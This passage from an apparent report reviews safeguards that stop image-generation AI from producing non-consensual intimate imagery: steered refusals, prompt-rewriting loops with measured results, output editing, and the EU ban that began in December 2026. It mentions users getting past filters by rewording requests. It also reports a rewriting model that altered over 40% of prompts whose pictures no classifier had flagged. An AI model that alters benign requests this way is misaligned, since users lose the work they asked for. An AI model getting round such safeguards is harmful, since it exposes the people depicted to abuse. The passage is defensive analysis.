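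*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a related method that keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering constructive alternatives. This seems better suited to image editing, because the user knows that the system has refused and can correct a misunderstanding. With either approach, the user may get a substitute they didn't want, and with safe completion they may not notice what is missing.

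### Rewriting the prompt or the picture

Other methods change the user's request automatically. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) had a model examine the original prompt and the resulting picture. The model could keep the picture or rewrite the prompt and try again, up to three times.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 49% to 18% after one round and to 13% after three. For sexual prompts, it fell from 63% to 22% and then 17%. An older method that rewrote the prompt without seeing a picture lowered the overall share to 24%. Checking the generated picture should help especially against rewording, since seemingly safe words can still produce an unsafe picture.

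Each round takes extra computing, and the picture matches the request less closely. The match score fell from 0.233 after one round to 0.212 after three. The smaller of the two rewriting models also intervened too often. It kept only 8% of the original pictures in the first round, although classifiers had found nothing inappropriate in about half of them. It must therefore have rewritten over 40% of all prompts even though the classifiers had not flagged the picture. The larger model kept 37%, and its pictures stayed closer to the request, but 16% of them were still inappropriate after three rounds.

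Editing a generated picture keeps it closer to the prompt than altering the input does. SafeEditor raised the share of safe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 85.3% to 94.4%, while the score for matching the prompt fell only from 33.6 to 32.6. PromptGuard, which alters the input, reached 96.9% but lowered the matching score to 25.1. Zhang and colleagues worked with pictures generated from text, so their results don't show how well SafeEditor would protect a real person in an uploaded photograph, where even a clothed result might be abusive.

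### The EU ban

A ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material began to apply in the European Union on 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act and explains its scope in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law.

Providers may not offer systems intended to make such material. They also may not offer a general system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make it unless they have taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that the rule for deployers, meaning those who use a system, applies only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

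The recital lists refusal training, checks on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, but it doesn't require every provider to use all of them. The measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They should also account for foreseeable ways around them "without significant technical modification". Rewording a request needs no technical modification, so a provider that tests only the first wording would probably fall short. If users find a way past the safeguards, the provider should take reasonable corrective action.

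The recital does not set how many attempts should be used to decide whether an outcome is reproducible. A system that produces a forbidden picture once in 1,000 identical requests might be treated differently from one that produces it half the time, even though a very persistent user could get the picture from either.

Many of the edits that caused the outcry over Grok appear to fall outside the ban. It covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. The ban would therefore usually not cover an ordinary swimwear edit, though other laws might. It also excludes medical uses with consent and changes such as brightening an existing intimate picture, so it should still allow some legitimate uses that a broad nudity filter would block.

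The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

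Enforcement has started unevenly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still reachable on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to act against such sites.
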